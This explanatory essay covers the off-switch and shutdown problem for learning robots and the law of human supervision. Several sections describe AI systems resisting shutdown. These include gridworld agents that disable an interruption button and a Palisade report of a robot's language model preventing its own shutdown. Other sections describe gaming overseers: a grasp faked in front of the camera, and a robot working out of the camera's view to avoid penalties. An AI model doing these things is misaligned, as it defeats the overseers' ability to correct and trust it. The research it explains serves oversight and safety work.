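The robot could also raise its average reward by preventing the interruption. Suppose blocking the stop signal reduced its reward by 0.2 per trip but let it carry boxes in any weather. Each trip would then be worth 0.8, and training would favour blocking the signal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small simulated test of this kind. One square interrupts the program half the time when it enters, and a button on a longer route disables the interruption. The program earns the most reward by taking the detour and pressing the button, so training it to maximise average reward is enough to favour this behaviour, even if it has no fear of being switched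 off.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the records of interrupted trips is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If a supervisor always stops a robot just before it falls down the stairs, and an engineer deletes those recordings, the remaining data will contain no sign that walking near the stairs is dangerous.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, and not as part of the task. In symbols:

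probability of an action = θ × I × (its probability under the stop routine) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the learned policy)

Here I is 1 when somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys at that step. A robot is safely interruptible if its learned policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. For any interruption rule and any behaviour while interrupted, this must hold under some schedule in which θ rises towards 1. The robot then obeys the button but otherwise acts as if nobody will ever press it again.

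θ has to start below 1 because a robot that always stops at the warehouse door never finds out what carrying a box is worth. One schedule that works in the proof is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the robot still ignores the button at about 7% of steps after a million steps. It draws again at every step, so a signal that lasts for several steps will nearly always get through, and a smaller c makes it more obedient from the start. Still, few supervisors would expect a safety proof to rely on a stop button that sometimes does nothing.

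Whether a robot is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + γ × (highest Q-value available in the next state)

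Sarsa: new estimate = reward + γ × (Q-value of the action the robot actually takes next)

γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the warehouse, suppose γ is close to 1 and each trip or sorted box counts as one complete job. The robot has gone outside, where carrying a box has a Q-value of 1 and shutting down has a Q-value of 0. It rains, and the person makes the robot shut down. Q-learning still uses the 1, because carrying was the best action available, so its estimate for going outside stays near 1. Sarsa uses the 0. After many trips, half of them wet, its estimate settles near 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

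Sarsa's estimate is correct if the interruptions continue, since trips outside then earn 0.5 on average. But the designers want the robot to learn the task as if there were no interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa achieves this. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the person imposed.

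The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. These last two assumptions fail in homes. A robot that has scalded somebody cannot return to the state before the accident, and nobody would let it try every action near a toddler even once. The proofs also cover only the long run, so they don't limit how biased a robot may be after its first month in a house.

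Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption. Many modern robots learn by methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can easily be made safe in the same way.

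They also leave open how to handle scheduled stops. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down whatever it is carrying at 1:59, so it should not act as if the stop will never come.

### When several robots learn together

A robot can also learn from interruptions to other robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because it earns more that way despite the penalty. If Adam later needs to slow down for snow,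 he will be afraid to brake even though his brakes work.

Applying a safe method to each car separately does not solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Q-learning keeps the property if every robot can observe the others' actions, but not if each sees only its own, because the same action then earns different rewards depending on whether a supervisor has interrupted another robot. Suppose two robots earn a reward only when they choose the same shelf, and a supervisor keeps sending one of them to shelf B. The other will learn that shelf A is a poor choice, although it would be just as good as B without the interruptions.

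The researchers restore the property by signaling every robot whenever any of them has been interrupted, and leaving those steps out of the training data. This deletion causes no bias because, in their model, the decision to interrupt depends on the current situation and action, not on how the action turns out. If a company deleted only the steps that ended badly, the robots would lose the evidence of danger, as in the staircase example. The proof covers only robots that learn with tables. The researchers leave neural networks for future work and warn that a network may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into.

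### The off-switch game

A robot that plans ahead might predict that a stop will reduce its reward, even if past stops have not biased its learning. One response, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is to make the robot uncertain about its reward, so that it treats being switched off as evidence that being off is better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

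In the game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is most valuable to a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on the kitchen table. Throwing them away is worth +10 if they are rubbish, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if the owner needs them, which has a probability of 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth:

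0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Throw the papers away at once | 2 |
| Wait for an owner who is never wrong | 6 |
| Wait for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 |
| Wait for an owner who is wrong 40% of the time | 2 |
| Wait for an owner who is wrong half the time | 1 |

Waiting is the best choice as long as the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it throws the papers away. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person makes fewer mistakes than it would.

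Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But they do not think a robot should defer to everybody. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They also model an adult who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If she wrongly approves 10% of actions worth −10, their formula implies that she approves an action worth −50 about once in 59,000 times. Real supervisors are less reliable. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone as the car approached a pedestrian, and the seriousness of the danger did not make her look up sooner.

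The game also leaves out the time and annoyance that each question causes the owner. If we subtract c for these, waiting for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5 − c, so the robot should ask about the papers only if c is less than 3. A designer could make the robot more uncertain so that it asks more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

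### When the robot is sure of itself

As a robot learns from its owner, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to wait. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, throwing them away has an expected value of 9.8, and waiting for a faultless owner to decide has an expected value of 9.9. It should then wait only if the owner is wrong less than 1% of the time. Process-industry regulators typically assume that an operator fails one time in ten, so most human supervisors would not be reliable enough.

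*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the opposite case, a capable system that treats its goal as settled and expects to learn nothing from being overridden. With almost any goal, even promoting human welfare, such a system has a reason to make overrides less likely. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such systems are.

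A robot's confidence may do little harm if it matches the robot's accuracy, because a robot that is right 99% of the time needs few corrections. However, language models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

Another reply is that the stop itself should make the robot less sure. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal that something very bad may happen otherwise, and that a system which cares about human preferences would take it into account. How much this helps depends on the stakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure about the papers and an owner who is wrong 10% of the time says "stop". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the papers are rubbish falls only to:

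(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 91.7%

The robot should still throw them away if the possible gain and loss are equal. But if a mistake would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, going ahead is worth 0.917 × 10 − 0.083 × 1,000, or about −74, and the robot should stop. Designers can therefore preserve some deference in a confident robot by giving serious harm enough weight. However, they have to get that weight right, and an off switch is supposed to protect against that kind of design error.

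### A sign error and a blind spot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of what people value. In his example, the robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a large gain. The error leads to a loss of 50 in half of those cases, or 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so the robot does more harm than good overall.

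Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot expects a large gain from carrying on. It is uncertain about the person's preferences, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but none of the possibilities it considers accounts for the programmers' mistake.

If the programmers make the robot obey the shutdown command regardless of its calculations, the person can get an average value of 0.9. But this stops working if the faulty robot can take a route where nobody is able to give the command. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes working robots shut down too. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose leaves the result to chance, since the robot will avoid the button for even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

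Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about its own model as well would take far too much computation, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a robot could first follow every order and check whether its model predicts those orders. This could expose some errors, but any that the check missed would still leave the robot unsafe. Carey's argument is a good reason to make the stop depend on one small, verified component rather than on everything the robot has learned. Stop buttons that bypass the learned software do this, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that conventional software around an AI model can also halt it, for example by cutting off its access.

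Even with a correct model and a faultless person, the robot may have a reason not to wait if it can see something the person can't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

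| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best plan is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan overall is for the assistant to run old code without asking, which happens half the time, and wait only when the code is modern. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

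Garber and colleagues find that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. A household robot can't send its owner every sensor reading, but it could show the most relevant ones when it asks a question.

*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot of this kind will shut down whenever it should. For example, the robot must know what the person has observed, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. In the obstacle experiment by McPherson and colleagues, people made several unnecessary interventions per trial.

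### The hand that only seemed to grasp

The supervisor's view matters even more when the supervisor's approval is the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour, and a person picked the clip closer to the goal. The software estimated a reward function that would explain these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the program to earn that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 such choices, taking less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

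The method failed when the task was to grasp an object. The simulated hand moved between the camera and the object and only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips approved, so the training reinforced the behaviour.

One camera shows direction well but depth poorly. A point x to the side of the camera's line of sight, at distance z, appears in the picture at a position proportional to x/z. A ball 10 centimetres to the side at a distance of 1 metre therefore appears in the same place as a hand 5 centimetres to the side at half a metre. The hand looks twice as large as it would beside the ball, but a person judging a short clip may not notice. A robot can learn to hover its hand between the camera and the ball without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever people approve of, and hovering in the right place is easier than grasping.

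OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. A second camera at the side would have shown the half-metre gap directly. Designers can also measure something a hovering hand can't produce, such as pressure on the fingertips or the weight of the object on the hand. A simple test is to have the robot lift the object and move it to another table.

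A second camera has blind spots too, and a robot rewarded for appearing to succeed on both cameras may eventually find them. It is therefore worth keeping at least one measurement, such as weight on a set of scales, out of training and using it only to check the result. If the success rate rises when measured by the cameras but not by the scales, the robot has probably learned to look successful without getting better at the task.

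Replacing the person with software does not remove the problem. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that judges a robot's progress from images and supplies the reward. Success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. The model's training included many examples of failure and of images that didn't match the instruction, to help it recognise when a robot was stuck or going backwards. These examples should make the model harder to fool, but when the robot's hand blocks the camera's view, the model has no more information than a person looking at the same image.

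The same effect could hide accidents. If a robot loses reward whenever its supervisor sees a spill, it can earn more by spilling less or by working where the camera can't see the floor.

### How far today's robots fit these models

Developers train many of today's robots by imitation, which gives them no direct incentive to avoid interruption because a policy that copies demonstrations doesn't add up rewards. In HG-DAgger, a takeover only adds examples of what the person did. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that roboticists often prefer imitation because it is more convenient and doesn't require writing a reward function. For these robots, the warehouse problem and the off-switch game are mostly warnings about what could happen if the training changes.

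Being interrupted has already changed what some robots learn. Luo and colleagues' method gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a human intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to need as few interventions as possible. The reasoning is that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learns from the penalty can learn to avoid the situation altogether.

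In simulation, the method performed on average two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the human corrections were poor. It also worked on a real robot arm with a person supervising. *UniIntervene* (2026), another method for training real robots, also penalizes human interventions in its training goal.

Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the robot does something bad. The method can go wrong if some bad actions are much harder to see than others. Suppose a robot can wash up in two places:

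| | Errors per task | Share the supervisor catches | Penalties per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| With its back to the camera | 0.3 | 20% | 0.06 |

With these invented figures, training would favour the second position, where the robot makes 50% more errors but receives a third as many penalties. The robot only has to try both positions often enough for this to happen, even if nobody teaches it what a supervisor is.

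A robot that uses a language model to plan may also respond to a stop command in ways that don't come from its robot training. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (February 2026) reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, and that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

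A company that penalises interventions can check for the washing-up problem by recording the robot with a camera that neither the supervisor nor the training software uses. If a growing share of the robot's errors happens outside the supervisor's view during training, the company should move the supervisor's camera or remove the penalty.

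## Who answers when a supervised robot does harm, and what does the law require?

It is hard to say who should answer for an injury caused by a robot's mistake if the supervisor could not see the mistake, the engineers did not program it, and the owner did not ask for it. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone deserves blame in such a case. Lawmakers have written rules that put a person in charge of the robot, but these rules differ greatly in what they require that person to do.

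### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. On his account, a person is responsible for an event only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

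No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its walk and finds that galloping saves battery power. It then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias considers such errors unavoidable because the robot learns by trial and error. He calls the result a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

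Matthias considered human supervision as a remedy but thought it often impossible, because a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information or acts too fast to follow. He added that if a human expert could control every machine, nobody would need the machines. This last claim goes too far for today's robots. Tau Robotics pays technicians to direct its cleaning robots now because it expects to need fewer technicians later, and one remote assistant can serve dozens of robotaxis.

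Matthias also requires more foresight than people normally expect before they blame someone. A driver who speeds through a village can't know which child will run into the road, but is still to blame for taking the risk. A company that releases a learning robot is in a similar position if it knows roughly how often the robot fails. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but the company can still decide whether the failure rate is low enough for a home with children. He does accept that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

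### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree that manufacturers may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do. They point out that even a mathematical proof that a learner will probably be almost right does not rule out a disaster on the rare occasions when it is wrong. But they think Matthias applies the control requirement too widely. A person may need control to deserve moral blame, but courts have long made people pay for damage they did not control.

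Parents may have to pay for damage done by a child they failed to look after properly, pet owners for damage by their animals, and factory owners for damage by their workers. Producers can be liable even when their causal connection to the damage is weaker, under the old principle that whoever takes the profits should also bear the losses. For learning robots, Marino and Tamburrini want society to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and how to share out the compensation.

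This solves the legal problem well but leaves the moral one largely unsolved. The injured child's family would receive money, but might never find anyone who had done wrong. The disagreement arises partly because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, while Marino and Tamburrini separate them.

European lawmakers have since followed the second approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, although the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

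Liability may also lead a company to hire supervisors, but not necessarily enough of them. The hypothetical household robot starts one dangerous event per 1,000 hours, and its full-time supervisor prevents 76% of these events. Suppose a supervisor costs $20 an hour, the company pays $40,000 for each accident, and a supervisor who watches ten robots prevents only 40% of the dangerous events.

| | One robot per supervisor | Ten robots per supervisor |
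|---|---|---|
| Compensation avoided per robot-hour | $30.40 | $16 |
| Supervisor's cost per robot-hour | $20 | $2 |
| Net saving per robot-hour | $10.40 | $14 |
| Accidents per 1,000 robot-hours | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The company saves more money with ten robots per supervisor than with one, even though people suffer two and a half times as many accidents. One robot per supervisor becomes cheaper only when an accident costs the company more than $50,000. A legislator who wants closer supervision must either raise the compensation for accidents or regulate supervision directly.

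### The moral crumple zone

Blame may also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its reputation, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

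American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. The manufacturer, Airbus, already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish also criticises regulators for certifying an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not pilots can really use that time. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and she argues that this did not change as automation took over much of the control.

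Operators do not always take the blame for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Broadcasters can easily show a video of a supervisor looking away months before investigators find a faulty risk assessment.

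Her article is about how the public assigns blame, and she says explicitly that it is not a study of legal liability. What happened to the people and companies involved in a particular accident helps show whether courts assign blame the same way.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

Days after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within about two weeks. The payment did not depend on establishing who was to blame, much as Marino and Tamburrini would have predicted.

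The criminal case took more than five years. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. She returned the case to the first office, which no longer had a conflict of interest because Uber was no longer a suspect.

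Vasquez was the only person charged over the death. The original charge, negligent homicide, carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame. They also disputed the claim that she had been watching television, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

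The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, but Uber had also given her the job of recording unusual events on a tablet. If her lawyers' account is true, another task from Uber was also competing for her attention.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had no control over the software, but she could brake and, according to the NTSB, probably had enough time to do so. The Air France pilots had to make sense of a confusing emergency, whereas she mainly had to look up, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away.

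The crumple zone is easier to see when the operator's treatment is compared with that of Uber's engineers, who faced no charges. Uber's self-driving division had no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, and no formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber changed the software and simulated the same events again. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking almost immediately. This is the company's own simulation, but it suggests that the engineers could have prevented the death without relying on the operator.

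The NTSB's report could not have corrected this imbalance in court. The Board investigates to find causes and prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Federal law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so lawyers have to establish the same facts separately.

### Four rules for the person in charge

A law can require a person to supervise a robot for reasons other than safety. *Robot Companions as Case-Scenario for Assessing the “Subjectivity” of Autonomous Agents*, by Stradella, Salvini and colleagues, gives the example of the early Google car, which could drive itself but had to carry a person "just for liability purposes". The paper also discusses the philosophical principle that anyone with a duty to act must have the power to act. By this standard, a rule that requires a person in the seat is incomplete unless it also gives that person the power to act.

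Rules can require a person, a capability or a result. A required capability might be a working remote stop, and a required result might be that the supervisor and robot together injure nobody in a million hours. The four rules below mostly require a person or a capability.

| Rule | What it demands | Limit on robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | A capability: the machine must inform the supervisor and accept a few commands | None |
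| EU AI Act, human oversight | A capability, and competent people to use it | None for robots |
| German law on driverless vehicles | A qualified person, and capabilities in the vehicle | No fixed number |
| San Francisco's 2017 rule on delivery robots | A person close to each robot | In practice, about one |

None of them sets a maximum accident rate or says what share of dangers the supervisor must catch.

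### The EU's supervisory function

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can move and work without constant interaction with an operator, to have a supervisory function "where relevant". The supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, as HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, explains in a guide for manufacturers.

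The annex allows the supervisor to start or stop the machine, or to move it to a safe position and into a safe state, but not to use the supervisory function to drive it through its ordinary work. The machine must show the supervisor completely and accurately what it is doing and where, and it must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. If the supervisory function is switched off, the machine must not be able to operate. The machine's control system must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when it receives a remote command.

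These requirements are sensible, but a manufacturer will struggle to show that a learning robot meets the duty to warn of unforeseen situations, because a robot that misjudges a situation with high confidence may not alert anyone.

The annex also permits the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. This prevents someone from restarting a machine blindly. However, the rule seems to apply to stopping as well, which would bar a supervisor whose camera has just failed from stopping the machine. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by making the machine stop automatically when the video feed fails.

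The regulation doesn't require anyone to watch continuously or limit how many machines one person may supervise. A warehouse could assign fifty robots to one person if each robot provided the required information and alerts. Whether that person could cope with three alerts at once would be a matter for the manufacturer's risk assessment and national workplace safety law.

The regulation does not cover many robots. It excludes most road vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical safety or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that irons shirts and waters plants is one. If it is, the regulation will not require a supervisory function for household humanoids, including those that work near children.

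The rules on modification matter for robots that learn from their supervisors. Anyone who changes a machine's software in a way the manufacturer did not foresee or plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the resulting danger requires certain new protective measures. The law calls such a change a substantial modification. HMS Networks describes a similar risk for a factory that creates new hazards by integrating a new machine into an existing system. If a robot's maker planned only for cardboard boxes and a factory's technicians teach it to handle molten metal, the factory could become legally responsible as a manufacturer. If the maker had planned for the learning, it would normally remain responsible.

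### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a broader approach. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

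Article 14 mainly requires the provider to build these capabilities into the system or to tell the user what to put in place. Another article requires the user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of robots per person, although Article 14 does generally require two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

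These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as software for hiring staff, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Whether Article 14 applies directly to a robot depends on which of two lists in the Act contains the relevant product law. The full high-risk duties can apply to products on the first list, while for products on the second, the EU has to take those duties into account when it writes the product's own rules. Road vehicles are on the second list, so Article 14 does not directly govern robotaxis. The 2024 text put machinery on the first, and machine builders' associations lobbied to move it to the second, arguing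 that manufacturers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules. A robot maker therefore needs to check the amended list as well as the new dates. If machinery moves, the rules for supervising a factory robot will come from the Machinery Regulation and any AI requirements that the EU adds to it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and it requires each one to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, not a company or software. The supervisor must be able to switch off the vehicle's driving system and approve manoeuvres the system proposes, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

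For example, a driverless bus may come up behind a broken-down lorry that it can pass only by crossing a solid line. The bus stops and suggests a way around. The supervisor may approve it only if the bus's data are good enough for the supervisor to judge the situation and the manoeuvre won't endanger anyone. The supervisor must also switch off the driving system when the bus signals that this is necessary, and contact any passengers after the bus has stopped itself in a safe state. If the radio link fails, the bus must reach that state without help.

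This law is stricter than the EU rules about who can be a supervisor. A 2022 regulation requires technical qualifications, such as a relevant engineering degree or technician certification, and specific training. The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, so it would permit a ratio like Waymo's if the operator could show the authorities that its staff could do the job. A surge of calls like San Francisco's would make that difficult.

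The supervisor's duty to judge a manoeuvre could expose them to blame. Suppose German law had applied to the agent who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Investigators would probably have asked whether the pictures were good enough for an answer. If they were not, the agent should have refused to let the car go. The law reduces the individual's financial risk by requiring the vehicle's owner to take out liability insurance that covers the technical supervisor, but insurance would not protect a careless supervisor from prosecution.

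### San Francisco's delivery robots

San Francisco adopted a much simpler rule in December 2017, after companies began testing delivery robots on its pavements. Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had first proposed banning them. The board instead required permits for testing and allowed at most three robots per company and nine in the city. The robots were restricted mainly to industrial districts and could travel no faster than 3 miles per hour. A human operator had to stay within 30 feet of each one.

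An escort 30 feet (about 9 metres) away needs more than six seconds to reach the robot at a normal walking pace. An escort with a stop button in hand and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could stop the robot within about 2.5 metres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The distance rule therefore protects people much better if the escort also has a remote control. A nearby escort can also help someone who has tripped over the robot or move it out of a wheelchair user's way.

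The rule made testing possible but gave companies little reason to expand. A company that pays somebody to walk beside each robot saves nothing on wages, since that person could carry the food. Matthias's remark about supplying every machine with a human expert fits this case. The delivery company Postmates received the city's first testing permit in August 2019, more than a year and a half after the vote. Its robot, Serve, went on to make most of its early deliveries in Los Angeles.

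Other places chose looser rules than San Francisco. Virginia passed a law earlier in 2017 that required an operator to control or monitor each delivery robot but not to walk beside it, so companies could supervise remotely. San Francisco's rule probably gave pedestrians more protection from each robot, but it also limited how many robots could operate and where, so it is hard to tell how much of that protection came from the escort.

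### Ben Green's objection

"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help officials decide whom to release from jail before trial. Green found that the policies assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but most of the research he reviewed suggests they can't do this reliably. People tend to follow bad advice in some cases and override good advice in others.

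Green worries most that such policies do harm as well as failing to help. A government agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official. This is close to Elish's crumple zone, except that a legal requirement to have a human in charge helps create it.

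He wants institutions to carry more of the burden. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all. It could not rely on human oversight without evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public or its elected representatives would then review the agency's justification and decide whether to approve it.

A robot company could do the equivalent by testing supervisors with planted dangers before releasing its robots and publishing how many they catch at each number of robots per person. A regulator could then refuse to allow forty robots per supervisor if supervisors caught 80% of dangers with one robot but only 20% with forty. This would improve considerably on the European rules, which require the means to supervise but do not require anyone to show that a person can use them well enough.

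However, Green studied advice to officials, which differs in some ways from supervising a robot. An official who reads a risk score often never learns whether it was right. A supervisor who sees a robot moving towards a toddler has much clearer evidence of a mistake, but far less time to act. Some human duties also don't depend on catching rare errors, such as calling an ambulance, talking to frightened passengers and moving a stopped car out of a fire engine's way.

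Keeping a human duty to supervise also has a practical benefit, even where supervisors perform poorly. In the earlier example, the bored supervisor of the improved robot still prevented most of the accidents. If lawmakers repeal the duty because people perform it badly, companies may save the wages without making the robot any safer. A better rule would let a company remove the supervisor only after showing that the robot alone causes no more harm than the robot and supervisor did together.

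That comparison would take a lot of evidence. If the robot and supervisor together cause one accident in 100,000 hours, the company would need about 300,000 accident-free hours without a supervisor to show, at 95% confidence, that the robot alone is no worse. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day would need just over a year to log those hours, and the company might have to start again after any update that changed how the robots behave. During the trial, the company should keep someone on call for emergencies and make its managers, as well as its operators, answerable for the decision to go ahead.
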